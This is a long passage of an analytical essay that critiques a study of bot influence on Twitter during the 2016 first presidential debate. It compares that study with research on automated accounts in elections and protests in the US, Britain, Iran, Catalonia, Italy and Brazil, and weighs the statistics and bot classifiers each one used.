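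This is a defensible definition of a bot, and it is close to the one used here. But the paper first defines socialbots as programs designed to look human, and its abstract describes socialbots as 2.5 times as influential as humans. A newspaper's automatic feed isn't designed to look human. The influence ratio could be correct for highly automated accounts but wrong for those that pose as people, which are the ones that worry political researchers.

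The likely-bot group also leaves out some real bots, because Twitter had ten months to suspend accounts before the researchers requested the scores. The suspended group partly makes up for this. Its higher influence is some support for the main finding, since membership in the group doesn't depend on BotOrNot. But Twitter also suspends people for abuse, and those people may well attract a lot of retweets.

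### Where the extra influence could come from

Rizoiu and colleagues write that some bots "are very highly followed, but most are simply ignored". On average, likely bots had ten times as many followers as likely humans, but the median likely bot had only 190, compared with 253 for the median likely human.

The influence formula gives accounts with very large followings most of the credit for retweets that come after their own. A few such accounts among the likely bots could therefore raise the group's average influence even if the other likely bots had little effect on anyone.

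The p-value gives a rough idea of how uneven the scores were. The paper mentions a t-test for one of its comparisons, and the others presumably used one too. In a t-test, a p-value of 0.0025 means the difference between the averages was about three times its standard error. The difference here is 1.5 times the likely humans' average, so the standard error is about half that average, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the averages is roughly 1.5 to 3.5.

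That interval is wide for a comparison of 17,561 accounts with half a million, which implies that influence scores varied enormously within at least one of the groups. In the most extreme case, nine of the likely bots would each be nearly 3,000 times as influential as the average likely human, and the rest would match that average. A t-test that allows the two groups to vary by different amounts would still give a p-value close to 0.0025. The real distribution was surely less extreme, but the test can't rule out that a few dozen accounts produced the whole difference.

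News organisations are obvious candidates. As a second invented example, suppose half of the likely bots were organisations four times as influential as ordinary users, and the other half were real bots with average influence. The group's average would be (4 + 1) / 2, or 2.5 times the ordinary level. This is the same ratio the study reported, even though the real bots in this example have no extra influence.

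Organisations could produce the 2.5 ratio even if they made up much less than half of the group. The ratio would be the same if 5% of the likely bots were organisations with 31 times the ordinary influence, or if 1% were organisations with 151 times. A national newspaper's account could plausibly have that much influence during a debate. The study linked only 435 of the 17,561 likely bots to a party, so the ratio mostly reflects accounts that showed no clear preference for either candidate. One would expect this of newsrooms, but most of the likely humans showed no clear preference either.

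Errors could also have made the ratio too low. If four in five likely bots were ordinary people with average influence, as in the 1% example, the real bots would have to be 8.5 times as influential as ordinary people for the group to average 2.5. Mislabelled accounts therefore make it impossible to know from the published averages whether real bots were more or less influential than people.

Accounts outside the four groups add to the uncertainty because the study doesn't report their average influence. Including them in the comparison as non-bots would leave the ratio at 2.5 if they were as influential as the likely humans, but lower it to about 1.5 if they were twice as influential. There is some reason to expect a drop, since the likely humans were less active than the general population and the blue area of the polarization map shows that highly influential accounts had a wide range of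 bot scores.

The bot score and the influence score also both depend on an account's popularity. The features that Varol and colleagues list for the BotOrNot classifier include an account's number of followers and how often other people retweet it. This overlap could create a difference between the groups, though the direction isn't clear, because a random forest can treat a large following as a sign of a human in one kind of account and a sign of a bot in another.

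In the ANU press release, Graham explained the ratio by saying that bots "attach themselves to influential human users" and were therefore more successful at getting real users to retweet them. He similarly told Luntz that bots tweet at influential people in the hope of a retweet. Some bots probably do this, but the paper doesn't test it. It doesn't report how many of the likely bots' retweets came from likely humans, so bots that retweeted one another could have got the same scores.

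### Republican and Democratic bots

The paper lists "bots are more likely to be pro-Republican" among its findings. Of the 435 partisan likely bots, 250 (57.5%) were pro-Republican, compared with 55.1% of the partisan likely humans. This gap of 2.4 percentage points is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. If ten of the 250 pro-Republican likely bots had been pro-Democrat instead, the two percentages would have been about the same.

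Likely bots leaned further towards the Republicans than partisan accounts as a whole, 51.1% of which were pro-Republican, and the difference is too large to be due to chance alone. But it arises because accounts outside all of the groups leaned slightly towards the Democrats, while accounts with very low and very high bot scores both leaned Republican. The published version of the paper mentions this pattern, which means that a high bot score didn't distinguish Republicans from Democrats any better than a very low one did.

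Another team's study of the same debate reported a larger partisan difference, though in traffic volume. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the First U.S. Presidential Debate* (2016) attributed about a third of pro-Trump traffic and a fifth of pro-Clinton traffic to bots and highly automated accounts.

The finding that pro-Republican bots were twice as influential comes from comparing 250 accounts with 185. By the same rough calculation as before, its p-value of 0.0096 gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 1.2 to 2.8. Seven very influential accounts among the 250 could produce both the ratio and the p-value. These might be bots, or they might be conservative media outlets or party organisations that schedule their tweets. A researcher could find out by reading through all 435 accounts in a day or two.

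According to the abstract and the paper's list of findings, pro-Republican bots were also more politically engaged than pro-Democrat ones. Neither includes the p-value for this comparison, which is 0.12. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if there were no real difference, so most researchers would not call it a finding.

The statistical evidence that likely bots were more engaged than likely humans is much stronger. But about the same share of accounts in both groups was partisan (2.5% and 2.4%), so the difference must come mainly from a minority of likely bots that used many partisan hashtags. Accounts outside the four groups were more likely to be partisan than those in either group (3.5%).

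### The researchers' own cautions

Rizoiu and colleagues make more cautious claims than much of the coverage of their work. In their abstract, they warn against "blanket statements" that software posing as people dominates political activity on Twitter. They reason that the classifier often labels accounts run by teams of people as bots, and that many of the most influential users were pro-Democrat, while most pro-Republican users were probably human and had middling influence.

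The paper's discussion adds some limitations. Many accounts had disappeared between the debate and the scoring. Sorting users into two parties ignores independents. The method estimates the average influence of accounts in a group, but not of the group as a whole, so it can't show, for example, whether Republican bots had more influence overall than Democratic humans. In the press release, Graham said that larger studies would be needed to determine whether bots had won Trump the election, although he called the results "robust". He told Luntz that the study didn't address how many people had changed their votes.

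Rizoiu and colleagues also defend their use of BotOrNot against the concern that its features might overlap with the political behaviour they measure. Such an overlap would create part of any correlation between bot scores and that behaviour. They reply that they measured partisanship and engagement from hashtags specific to the debate, while BotOrNot was trained before the election and without those hashtags. They concede that engagement might be loosely related to how active an account is, but note that it counts hashtags, not tweets, so someone can get a high score from a few very partisan tweets.

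This is a good defence of the partisanship results, but it is weaker for engagement, because an account that tweets more has more chances to use a hashtag, and the number of tweets is one of BotOrNot's features. The defence doesn't cover influence, and the paper doesn't discuss the overlap in follower counts and retweets, which directly affects the 2.5 ratio.

### The reanalysis that would decide

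The most useful reanalysis would begin by labelling the likely bots with the highest influence scores. If a small number of accounts produce most of the difference, a few hundred labels would show whether they were newsrooms, celebrities, automated accounts or fake people. Labelling a random sample of the other likely bots would show what share were automated. Researchers could then calculate the average influence of the real bots and of the organisations separately. If the ratio fell to about 1 without the organisations, the study would have measured the popularity of newsrooms. If it stayed near 2.5 for automated accounts that posed as people, the original claim would be much stronger.

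A second comparison would avoid the model of hidden paths. Twitter records how many retweets each original tweet receives, so researchers could compare these counts for bots and humans without choosing a decay rate or deciding how much weight to give followers. This comparison would leave out bots that only retweet others, but it would show whether the gap appears in the data that require the fewest assumptions.

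The same researchers could also compare bots with humans who had similar numbers of followers and posted at similar times in the evening. An account with a million followers will usually get more retweets than one with 200, whoever runs it. If bots still had more influence than these humans, their behaviour might explain the difference. Otherwise, the ratio would reflect the large followings of a few accounts in the bot group.

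Outsiders can't do any of this with what the team has released. The public repository for *Cascade Influence* contains the program, the list of partisan hashtags and the 20 newspaper cascades, but no tweets, account names or bot scores from the debate. Other researchers have published far more. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2025) released almost 40 gigabytes of code and data for their work on reconstructing cascades, *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*.

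Gallwitz and Kreil found that researchers in this field were "extremely reluctant" to share their lists of supposed bots, so the debate-night team is not unusual. If the team still has the original tweets, it could label the accounts from their saved profiles and posts, including accounts that Twitter has since suspended, without new access to Twitter's data. The 435 partisan likely bots would be a manageable place to start.

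## Findings from other elections and protests

Other teams have compared bots with people in political discussions on Twitter and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions, with some finding bots at the centre of the conversation and others at its edge. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Bots nearly always look important when researchers count posts, partly because many researchers identify bots by how much they post. Counts of retweets received and measures of network position give mixed results. None of the studies below estimated cascade influence, so none repeats the debate-night measurement.

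### How much likely bots posted

The Oxford Internet Institute's memo on the first 2016 debate began a series. A later memo, *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016), compared the three presidential debates with the week of the election. It defined "highly automated" accounts as those that posted at least 50 times a day with the tracked hashtags, and did not use a classifier. These accounts posted 23.3% of 9 million tweets from 26 to 29 September, a period that includes the first debate. Their share was 27.2% around the third debate and 17.9% in the first nine days of November.

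A definition like this guarantees part of the result. In the November sample, 4,160 of 3.7 million accounts met the threshold, which meant at least 450 tweets each over nine days. Together, those accounts must have posted at least 1.87 million tweets, or about 10% of the total. Kollanyi and colleagues acknowledge that very active people could reach the threshold and that some bots post too rarely to do so.

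Highly automated accounts posted 4.4 pro-Trump tweets for each pro-Clinton one around the first debate, and 4.9 in November. The other accounts also posted more pro-Trump tweets in November, about 2.6 for each pro-Clinton one. Highly automated accounts produced a larger share of the pro-Trump tweets (22.9%) than of the pro-Clinton ones (13.6%).

In *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) made the often-cited estimate that about 400,000 bots, 15% of the accounts discussing the same campaign, posted 19% of the tweets. They collected 20.7 million tweets from 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October 2016, and used BotOrNot with a threshold of 0.5. Twitter's download limits kept them from scoring every account, so they scored only the 50,000 most active. BotOrNot rated 7,183 of these as bots, and those accounts had posted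 2.3 million tweets.

The estimate of 400,000 bots is extrapolated from 7,183 and assumes that bots were as common among the other 2.7 million accounts as among the 50,000 most active. That is unlikely, since bots typically post a lot and frequent posting is one of the features BotOrNot uses to identify them. The assumption also oddly implies that the 393,000 or so extra bots posted about 1.5 million tweets between them, or fewer than four each in the whole collection.

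If none of the unscored accounts were bots, likely bots would make up 0.3% of the accounts and 11% of the tweets. The estimate for tweets is therefore fairly robust to the sampling problem, at between 11% and 19%, while the number of likely bots could be anywhere from 7,000 to 400,000. These ranges don't account for BotOrNot's own errors.

Bessi and Ferrara also found that likely bots posted at a steady rate, while people posted in response to events. At the peaks after the debates, likely bots posted about 10,000 tweets an hour and people posted 60,000 to 80,000. The Oxford Internet Institute memo similarly attributes most of the extra traffic around the first debate to real users using neutral hashtags. A study of the debate therefore looks at bots when people are posting the most.

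Two later US studies attribute even larger shares of tweets to bots. Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano (2020), in *Down the bot hole*, analysed 98 million tweets from the year around the 2018 midterm elections. Botometer rated 20% of the 943,126 accounts as bots, and these posted 43% of the tweets. Rossetti and Zaman (2023), in *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump*, collected 67.7 million tweets from 3.6 million accounts between December 2019 and March 2020. They classified 24,150 accounts (less than 1%) as bots, and these posted 31% of the tweets.

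Rossetti and Zaman found their bots with a program that uses only data on who retweets whom. It gives each account a probability of being a bot, based on the assumption that bots retweet people a lot and seldom retweet other bots. The researchers set the threshold where a cluster of high probabilities began, which was about 0.8 on the day they show as an example. They define a bot as an account that retweets at an unusually high rate, so the bots' high output is again partly a result of the definition. The bots averaged about 870 tweets each, or roughly eight a day, which a keen supporter of either side could post by hand.

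Across these four studies, the likely bots' share of accounts ranges from 0.1% to 20%, but their share of tweets ranges only from 18% to 43%. It seems well established that in each case a fairly small number of very active accounts produced a large part of the conversation. The studies provide much less evidence about how many of those accounts were automated.

The longest data series comes from Brazil. In *Echoes of Automation*, Bal and Pacheco (2025) examined more than 315 million tweets from August 2018, just before a presidential election, to June 2022. They scored accounts with BotometerLite, a faster version of Botometer, and repeated the analysis at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At the two lower thresholds, only 5% to 10% of the likely bots' posts were original tweets. In October 2018, the likely bots' vocabulary was also more repetitive than people's and centred on Jair Bolsonaro,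 who won the election.

The bot-score threshold changed some of the results. At 0.9, the share of replies among the likely bots' posts jumped from about 25% to nearly 80% after the 2018 election. The likely bots' emotional tone was flatter than people's at 0.5 and 0.7, but had sharper spikes at 0.9. The thresholds may pick out different kinds of bot, or the strictest group may contain so few accounts that a handful can move the average. Bal and Pacheco call bots "amplifiers", but they measured what bots posted, not whether anyone saw or shared it. Their data are the most recent of any study discussed here, and they end before X restricted researchers' access.

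### How often people retweeted them

The number of retweets an account receives is a better guide to its influence than the number of posts it sends, but for bots it reflects only the tweets they write themselves. In Luceri and colleagues' midterm data, 81% of the posts by likely bots were retweets, which this count leaves out.

Bessi and Ferrara found that people retweeted likely bots at about the same rate as they retweeted other people, and concluded that bots were very effective at spreading information. However, people replied to other people about ten times as much as to likely bots. A plausible explanation is that a retweet requires only a glance at a message, whereas people who reply are more likely to look at who wrote it. The retweet result comes from comparing two distribution curves, and the paper gives no average per bot or per tweet to compare with the debate-night ratio.

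In Luceri and colleagues' data, likely bots were 20% of the accounts and received 41% of the retweets. The study's totals imply that the average likely bot received 2.9 times as many retweets as the average likely human, which is close to the debate-night ratio of 2.5. But likely bots also wrote 37% of the original tweets, so they received only about 1.2 times as many retweets per original tweet as likely humans did.

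Even that small lead depends on bots retweeting bots. Half of the retweets by likely bots went to other likely bots, while about a third of the retweets by likely humans went to likely bots. The paper calls that third alarming, though it is roughly what one would expect if people ignored who had written a tweet. Counting only retweets by likely humans, a tweet by a likely bot got slightly fewer than a tweet by a likely human.

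The midterm figures suggest that likely bots can have a large advantage per account but almost none per post. This difference matters when comparing them with the debate study, because cascade influence is an average per tweet. The midterm figures don't refute the debate-night result, since they leave out any credit for retweeting others.

Likely bots did much worse in Britain. Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2022), in *Brexit and bots*, collected more than 10 million English-language tweets containing the word "Brexit" in the weeks around the December 2019 general election. They used Botometer version 4 and counted unverified accounts as bots if their complete automation probability was at least 0.43. They chose that threshold so that the top 7% of users would qualify, so the overall number of likely bots is not a finding of the study.

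They sorted users into communities according to which verified accounts they retweeted, and reported the average number of retweets that each type of user received:

| Community | Verified users | Other genuine users | Likely bots | Suspended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Brexit | 1,255.9 | 21.3 | 3.5 | 11.9 |
| Pro-Brexit | 2,924.1 | 23.1 | 5.7 | 19.5 |
| Pro-Trump | 1,777.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
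| Labour | 3,051.2 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

Across all eight communities in the study, likely bots received an average of about 4.2 retweets each, roughly a quarter of the 17.7 or so that unverified genuine users received. These averages are weighted by the number of users of each type. Unverified genuine users gave less than 1% of their retweets to likely bots and about 42% to verified accounts.

The pro-Trump community is the exception. Its likely bots received more than three times as many retweets as its genuine users. This fits the debate-night finding that pro-Republican bots were more influential than pro-Democrat ones, and adds a second dataset with the same pattern. But only about 4,200 likely bots belonged to this community, and they received some 61,000 retweets in total. A few popular accounts could have received most of those.

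Some of the likely bots in the British data may also have been people who rarely use Twitter. The share of daily users rated as bots rose from about 2% to 11% in the week before the vote and then fell back. The new likely bots posted less than those already in the discussion. Bruno and colleagues interpret the rise as an injection of new bots after a television debate. But an election also draws in people who seldom tweet, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that new and inactive accounts tended to get high bot scores. Such people would receive few retweets, which would lower the average for likely bots.

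For *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter*, Mohammadi, Moradi and colleagues (2022) collected 8.8 million tweets from 153,115 users who had posted hashtags about Iran's presidential election of June 2021. The users formed two camps, one in favour of voting and the other calling for a boycott. The most retweeted 1% of users had an average complete automation probability of 0.81 in one camp and 0.78 in the other.

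The researchers scored only the top accounts, so there is no way to know whether ordinary users in Iran would have scored lower. This weakens what would otherwise be the strongest case for influential bots anywhere. They also report that no leading account in the pro-voting camp scored below 0.3, their cut-off there for a genuine user, but it is hard to believe that no candidate had a real person among their most retweeted supporters. Botometer's weakness in languages other than English may have raised the scores, but it can't be the full explanation, because leading supporters of two politicians, Hemmati and Ahmadinejad, had notably lower scores in the same language.

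### Verified accounts, likely bots and everyone else

The studies so far mostly compare two groups, bots and people. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) compares three groups. It covers two protest movements, the Yellow Vests in France in late 2018 (about 880,000 Twitter users) and the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017 (about 630,000). Spain's government opposed the referendum, and the researchers treat it as an act of civil disobedience.

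They trained their own classifier on public collections of labelled accounts, then split the accounts it rated as bots by whether Twitter had verified them. The verified accounts became the "media" group, which contained news organisations, journalists and public figures and made up less than 1% of users in both countries. The unverified accounts, about four in ten users, were labelled "bots". Everyone else, about six in ten, counted as "human".

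Their main measure was the number of retweets an account received. To find out what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the three labels among the accounts many times and recalculated each group's average. Media accounts received far more retweets than in the shuffled data, and human accounts received significantly fewer. Likely bots made significantly more retweets than expected by chance, but didn't receive significantly more.

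Large followings could explain some of this, so the researchers also ran regressions that controlled for the numbers of followers, accounts followed and retweets made. Media accounts were still well ahead, but likely bots were only slightly ahead of humans. A separate model of individual tweets, which also controlled for how positive or negative the wording was, gave the same order. The debate-night study did not include a comparison of this kind.

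González-Bailón and De Domenico then asked whether bots had changed which news outlets got attention. They obtained visitor figures for French and Spanish news sites, and found Twitter accounts for 126 of the 177 French outlets and 73 of the 149 Spanish ones. The outlets with the most readers on the web were not the ones with the most retweets. Outlets that did better on Twitter than on the web were retweeted by a larger number of likely bots, but also by more people, so the number of bots alone doesn't show that bots boosted them. The relationship disappeared when the researchers measured likely bots as a share of all the accounts retweeting an outlet.

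The conclusion about media accounts is strong, because it depends mostly on Twitter's verification badge and very little on the classifier. The conclusion about bots and humans is weaker. The classifier rated four in ten accounts as bots, and most other studies find far fewer, so it probably mislabelled many people. The researchers warn that such systems may perform worse on accounts unlike those in the training data. If most of the "bots" were people, this group's slight lead might only mean that people who look a little automated, perhaps because they tweet a lot, get a few more retweets.

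The media accounts were also a tiny minority and attracted only a small fraction of all retweets. Likely bots posted more in total and reached more people, so someone who followed the protests mainly through ordinary users might have seen far more from likely bots than from journalists.

#### How this fits the debate-night ratio

The debate-night study grouped together all accounts with a bot score of at least 0.6, whether or not Twitter had verified them. Grouping the protest data the same way would merge the media accounts with the unverified likely bots. Media accounts would make up about 1.2% of the merged group in both countries.

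If the unverified likely bots were 1.1 times as influential as ordinary people, the media accounts would have to be about 120 times as influential for the merged group to average 2.5. With the same weighting as before, verified users in Bruno and colleagues' British data received about 90 times as many retweets as other genuine users, which is not far from that ratio. If the media accounts were 90 times as influential, the merged group would average about 2.2.

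This calculation shows that the two studies are compatible, but it combines different countries, events and measures, so it doesn't show that verified accounts produced the debate-night ratio. The debate-night team could quickly check whether they did if it still has the tweets, because Twitter's data in 2016 recorded whether each tweet came from a verified account.

#### What a repeat on X would measure

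In 2017 and 2018, a blue badge meant that Twitter had judged an account to be authentic and of public interest. X now sells the badge as part of a subscription and gives subscribers' posts more prominence. A bot's operator can therefore buy a badge, while a well-known journalist who chooses not to subscribe may not have one.

Repeating the analysis on X with the same three definitions would therefore put paying bots in the "media" group and some real journalists among the "bots" or "humans". If badge holders received more retweets, this could reflect their public standing, the prominence X had sold them, or both. A meaningful repeat would need a list of news organisations and public figures compiled without using the badge. Comparing bots with and without a subscription would also show how much of an advantage a bot can buy.

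In a 2021 summary from her university, Yount's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, González-Bailón was already stressing that platforms should clearly define their rules for verification. She also said that the study hadn't examined other ways bots might have an effect, such as taking over hashtags or gaming the algorithm that ranks posts.

### Position in the network

Some researchers map who interacts with whom and ask whether bots are near the centre. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, studied the Catalan referendum, one of the two events in the 2021 paper. Their classifier used ten pieces of profile information and rated nearly a third of the users as bots. These accounts produced 23.6% of the posts. People were on average 1.8 times as central as likely bots by PageRank,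 the opposite order from the 2021 paper.

De Domenico worked on both papers, and their results conflict mostly because they measured influence differently. The 2021 paper counted retweets among all users. The 2018 paper calculated PageRank within a core of about 12,600 accounts, linking two accounts only if one had both retweeted the other and replied to or mentioned it. Likely bots that many people retweet but nobody replies to or mentions would rank high by retweet count but might not appear in the PageRank network. The papers also used different classifiers, so they didn't label the same set of accounts as likely bots.

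Stella and colleagues argue that likely bots had influence despite being at the edge of the network, because they directed their activity at well-connected people. The people who received the most interactions from likely bots also tended to receive the most from other people, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The researchers interpret this as strategic targeting, but likely bots could equally have been retweeting whatever was popular, as ordinary users do.

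They also found that certain hostile associations, such as those between independence and "fight" or "dictatorship", came only from likely bots, and only in the group that supported independence. This is better evidence of deliberate campaigning, but in a sample of 2,413 tweets that they read, likely bots mainly passed on news headlines from popular accounts.

Two of the US studies instead used k-cores. To find a k-core, one repeatedly removes accounts with fewer than k links until every remaining account has at least k links to other remaining accounts. Accounts that remain at a high k are deeply embedded in the network. Bessi and Ferrara found that the share of likely bots rose from about 3% to more than 12% as k increased from 10 to 100. In the midterm data, Luceri and colleagues found that "hyperactive" likely bots, those posting more than once a day, became more common towards the centre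 of the network.

A k-core normally counts links in both directions, so an account can reach a higher core by retweeting as well as by being retweeted. An account that retweets 500 prominent people could reach the innermost core even if nobody retweeted it. Another problem with the 2016 figures is that the researchers had scored only the 50,000 most active accounts, 14% of which were likely bots. A core full of very active accounts would contain about 12% bots even if being a bot made no difference.

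Bruno and colleagues placed the British likely bots on the edge of the retweet network because these accounts tended to score low both on importance within their own community and on how widely their retweet links extended to other communities. Their network also did not record who had retweeted whom, and they acknowledge that the scores may be low because many likely bots posted only one or a few retweets. The British and American results are less contradictory than they look, because very active accounts end up in the middle of these networks and quiet ones on the edge, and the researchers' definitions of a bot selected quiet accounts in Britain and very active ones in America. Neither result shows that other users paid attention to the bots.

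### Support for particular politicians

In *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter*, Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues (2019) examined whether a group of bots might matter more to one politician than to the conversation as a whole. They studied a policy dispute rather than an election or a protest, collecting about 1.1 million Italian tweets about migration across the Mediterranean from 127,275 accounts over a month in January and February 2019. A classifier based on profile information rated 9,396 of the accounts, or 7%, as bots.

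Two accounts can be linked by retweets just because a tweet is popular or a user is very active. Caldarelli and colleagues therefore calculated how many links to expect from each user's activity and each tweet's popularity, and kept only links that exceeded this expectation. This left 14,883 users. Likely bots made up 2.5% of them, compared with 7% before this filtering, so most of the likely bots had retweeted no more selectively than chance would predict.

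Among the remaining accounts, the researchers found a "squad" of 22 likely bots that each retweeted more than one of 22 right-wing or pro-government accounts. Nine of these accounts were among the ten most effective at spreading content, including those of Matteo Salvini, then interior minister, and Giorgia Meloni, who later became prime minister. All the likely bots that retweeted one right-wing account also retweeted both Salvini and Meloni.

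The paper's figures only weakly support the claim in its abstract that the strongest accounts had more bots among their followers than expected. Of the 20 most effective accounts, only Salvini's and Meloni's had an above-average share of likely bots among the users who retweeted them. Salvini had about 80 among 3,473, compared with about 76 at the average rate. Meloni had about 42 among 1,303, compared with 29. The other 18 accounts had below-average shares, and five of them had no likely bots.

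The study is decent evidence that a few accounts consistently supported several politicians on the same side, but it gives little reason to think that those politicians owed their prominence to bots. Twenty-two accounts can retweet a message many times, but thousands of other people were already retweeting Salvini.

The American impeachment data contained far more likely bots. Rossetti and Zaman found that those on Trump's side had retweeted him 765,512 times, more than twice as often as they retweeted anyone else. Of the 14,005 pro-Trump likely bots, 8,265 retweeted one tweet in which he complained about Senator Joe Manchin. The anti-Trump likely bots retweeted political commentators most and spread their retweets more evenly. These figures show whom the accounts supported but not whether they widened anyone's audience.

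### Modelled effects on opinion

Rossetti and Zaman also tried to estimate how far likely bots could have shifted opinion about the impeachment. They used generalised harmonic influence centrality, a measure based on a mathematical model of persuasion. In this model, people's opinions move towards those of the accounts they follow, and accounts that post more have more influence. Some accounts are "stubborn", meaning their opinions never change. The measure is how much a group of bots changes the average opinion once opinions in the model have settled. The researchers calculated it for each day's active accounts, using a network of 53.6 million follower links.

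The average pro-Trump likely bot had about the same impact as the average anti-Trump one, with a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). This doesn't match the debate-night finding that pro-Republican bots were twice as influential as pro-Democrat ones, though the two measures are very different. As a group, anti-Trump likely bots had more impact on most days, even though there were fewer of them.

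Likely bots that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory had less impact per account than either group. Their followers were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be on the same political side already, and the model assigns little impact to bots for reaching people who agree with them. That is reasonable if the aim is to change minds, but the model doesn't measure whether bots made existing believers more committed or more active, which may be what their operators wanted.

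These numbers come from a model that assumes people move towards what they read, not from observing anyone change an opinion. The model would therefore give some impact to any account with followers who disagree with it. It is more useful for comparing groups of bots than for deciding whether bots had an effect at all.

### The studies side by side

The table lists each study's main measure and result. The percentage of accounts labeled as bots depends heavily on the classifier, so the rows are not estimates of the same quantity.

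| Study | Discussion | How it identified bots | Main measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kollanyi and colleagues | US election, 2016 | At least 50 tweets a day | Share of tweets | 23% around the first debate, 18% around the vote |
| Bessi and Ferrara | US election, 2016 | BotOrNot, above 0.5, top 50,000 accounts only | Share of tweets; retweets by people | 19% by extrapolation, at least 11%; people retweeted bots about as often as people |
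| Luceri and colleagues | US midterms, 2018 | Botometer | Retweets received; k-core | About 2.9 times as many per account, but only 1.2 times per original tweet; very active bots central |
| Bruno and colleagues | UK election, 2019 | Botometer, automation probability of 0.43 or more | Retweets received; place in community | About a quarter as many as other genuine users; peripheral |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Iranian election, 2021 | Botometer, top accounts only | Bot ratings of the most retweeted 1% | Very high in both camps, with no ordinary users for comparison |
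| González-Bailón and De Domenico | Catalan referendum, 2017; Yellow Vests, 2018 | Own classifier, split by verification | Retweets received | Verified media far ahead; bots slightly ahead of humans |
| Stella and colleagues | Catalan referendum, 2017 | Classifier using ten profile features | PageRank in the core network | People 1.8 times as central as bots |
| Caldarelli and colleagues | Italian migration debate, 2019 | Classifier using profile features | Bots among the retweeters of leading accounts | 22 shared bots; above-average share for only two of the top 20 accounts |
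| Rossetti and Zaman | Trump impeachment, 2019–20 | Excessive retweeting | Share of tweets; modelled shift in opinion | 31% of tweets; similar impact per bot on both sides |
| Bal and Pacheco | Brazilian politics, 2018–22 | BotometerLite at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Types of post, tone and topics | Few original tweets and a narrow focus on Bolsonaro; influence not measured |

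## Whether bot retweets widen the reach of political posts

The election and protest studies show how much likely bots posted and how many retweets they drew, but not whether the bots helped political posts reach more people. High cascade influence doesn't prove that they did. People might have shared the posts without the bots, especially if the bots picked posts that were already spreading, and some of the retweets may have come from other bots.

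### The comparison that would measure amplification

Researchers may be able to find out how many people saw the posts that bots retweeted. They can't observe how many would have seen the same posts without the bots, so the obvious substitute is the audience of posts that the bots ignored. That comparison mixes two things:

$$V_{\text{bots}}-V_{\text{ignored}}=(V_{\text{bots}}-V_{\text{without}})+(V_{\text{without}}-V_{\text{ignored}})$$

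$V_{\text{bots}}$ is the average audience of the posts that bots retweeted, $V_{\text{ignored}}$ is the average audience of those they ignored, and $V_{\text{without}}$ is the average audience that the retweeted posts would have had without the bots. The first bracket is amplification. The second is the advantage that the retweeted posts would have had anyway, because bots chose popular ones. If the three averages are 500, 100 and 480 people, the gap is 400 people, of which amplification accounts for 20 and the bots' choice of posts for 380.

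An experiment could remove the head start. Researchers would collect a few thousand political posts, randomly decide whether a group of bots retweets each one, and count the human users who later see or share it. A platform could instead hide suspected bots' retweets for a random half of posts. None of the studies below ran either experiment with political posts.

Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) came fairly close to testing whether bot retweets widen the reach of political posts in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*. They ran 39 Twitter bots, which gathered human followers and then promoted harmless messages with hashtags such as #getyourflushot and #highfiveastranger. The researchers decided what to promote and when, so the bots were not just joining in with something that was already spreading.

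The experiment tested two theories of how messages spread. In simple contagion, every exposure has the same chance of getting someone to pass the message on. In complex contagion, the chance depends on how many different accounts the person has seen it from. The complex model fitted the data better, which suggests that several bots with followers in common can spread a message more effectively than one bot that repeats it.

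This is good evidence that bots with real followers can get people to spread a message. But it is poor evidence of how much bots add to that spread during a presidential debate, when huge numbers of people are already posting and most have picked a side. The experiment also compared two models of how messages spread and did not compare messages with and without bots.

### Deleting bots from the data

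An easier approach is to delete the likely bots from existing data and see how much smaller the cascades become. The result depends on whether the retweets that descend from a bot's retweet are deleted too. Suppose Ben, a bot, retweets Ana's tweet, then Cara retweets it from Ben and Dan retweets it from Cara. Deleting only Ben's retweet leaves two of the three retweets, while also deleting those that descend from it leaves none. The first calculation assumes that Cara and Dan would have found the tweet anyway, and the second assumes that they had no other way to find it.

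In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked rumours, a collection that DeVerna and colleagues later used to test their reconstructions. False rumours spread further and faster than true ones, with or without likely bots in the data. Including the bots sped up both kinds by about the same amount, so the researchers concluded that people were responsible for the difference.

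This result compares only the relative spread of true and false rumours, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that bots don't matter. If bots had doubled the spread of both kinds, the relative gap between them would be the same.

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) put much more emphasis on bots in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*. They collected all 13.6 million tweets posted between May 2016 and March 2017 that linked to articles from 120 websites that journalists and fact-checkers had listed as unreliable. They then used Botometer to score a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared at least one of the articles. At a threshold of 0.5, 6% were likely bots, and these had posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to the sites. A third of the accounts that shared the most such links were likely bots.

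Researchers disconnected accounts one at a time from a retweet network that covered the six months before the election and contained 630,368 accounts, then measured what remained. Disconnecting the most retweeted accounts first had the largest effect, and most of those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Disconnecting the accounts with the highest bot scores was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation. It also worked well for reducing the number of retweets, but only after more than 10% of the accounts had been disconnected.

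Ten percent is more than the share of likely bots in the random sample. If likely bots were about as common in the network, the method began to work well, as measured by retweets, only after it had removed all the likely bots and begun removing accounts that the study counted as human. Counting different articles instead favours the bot explanation more, but it gives an article with two retweets the same weight as one with 30,000. Most of the articles got almost no attention, so removing the bots may mostly have removed articles that hardly anyone saw.

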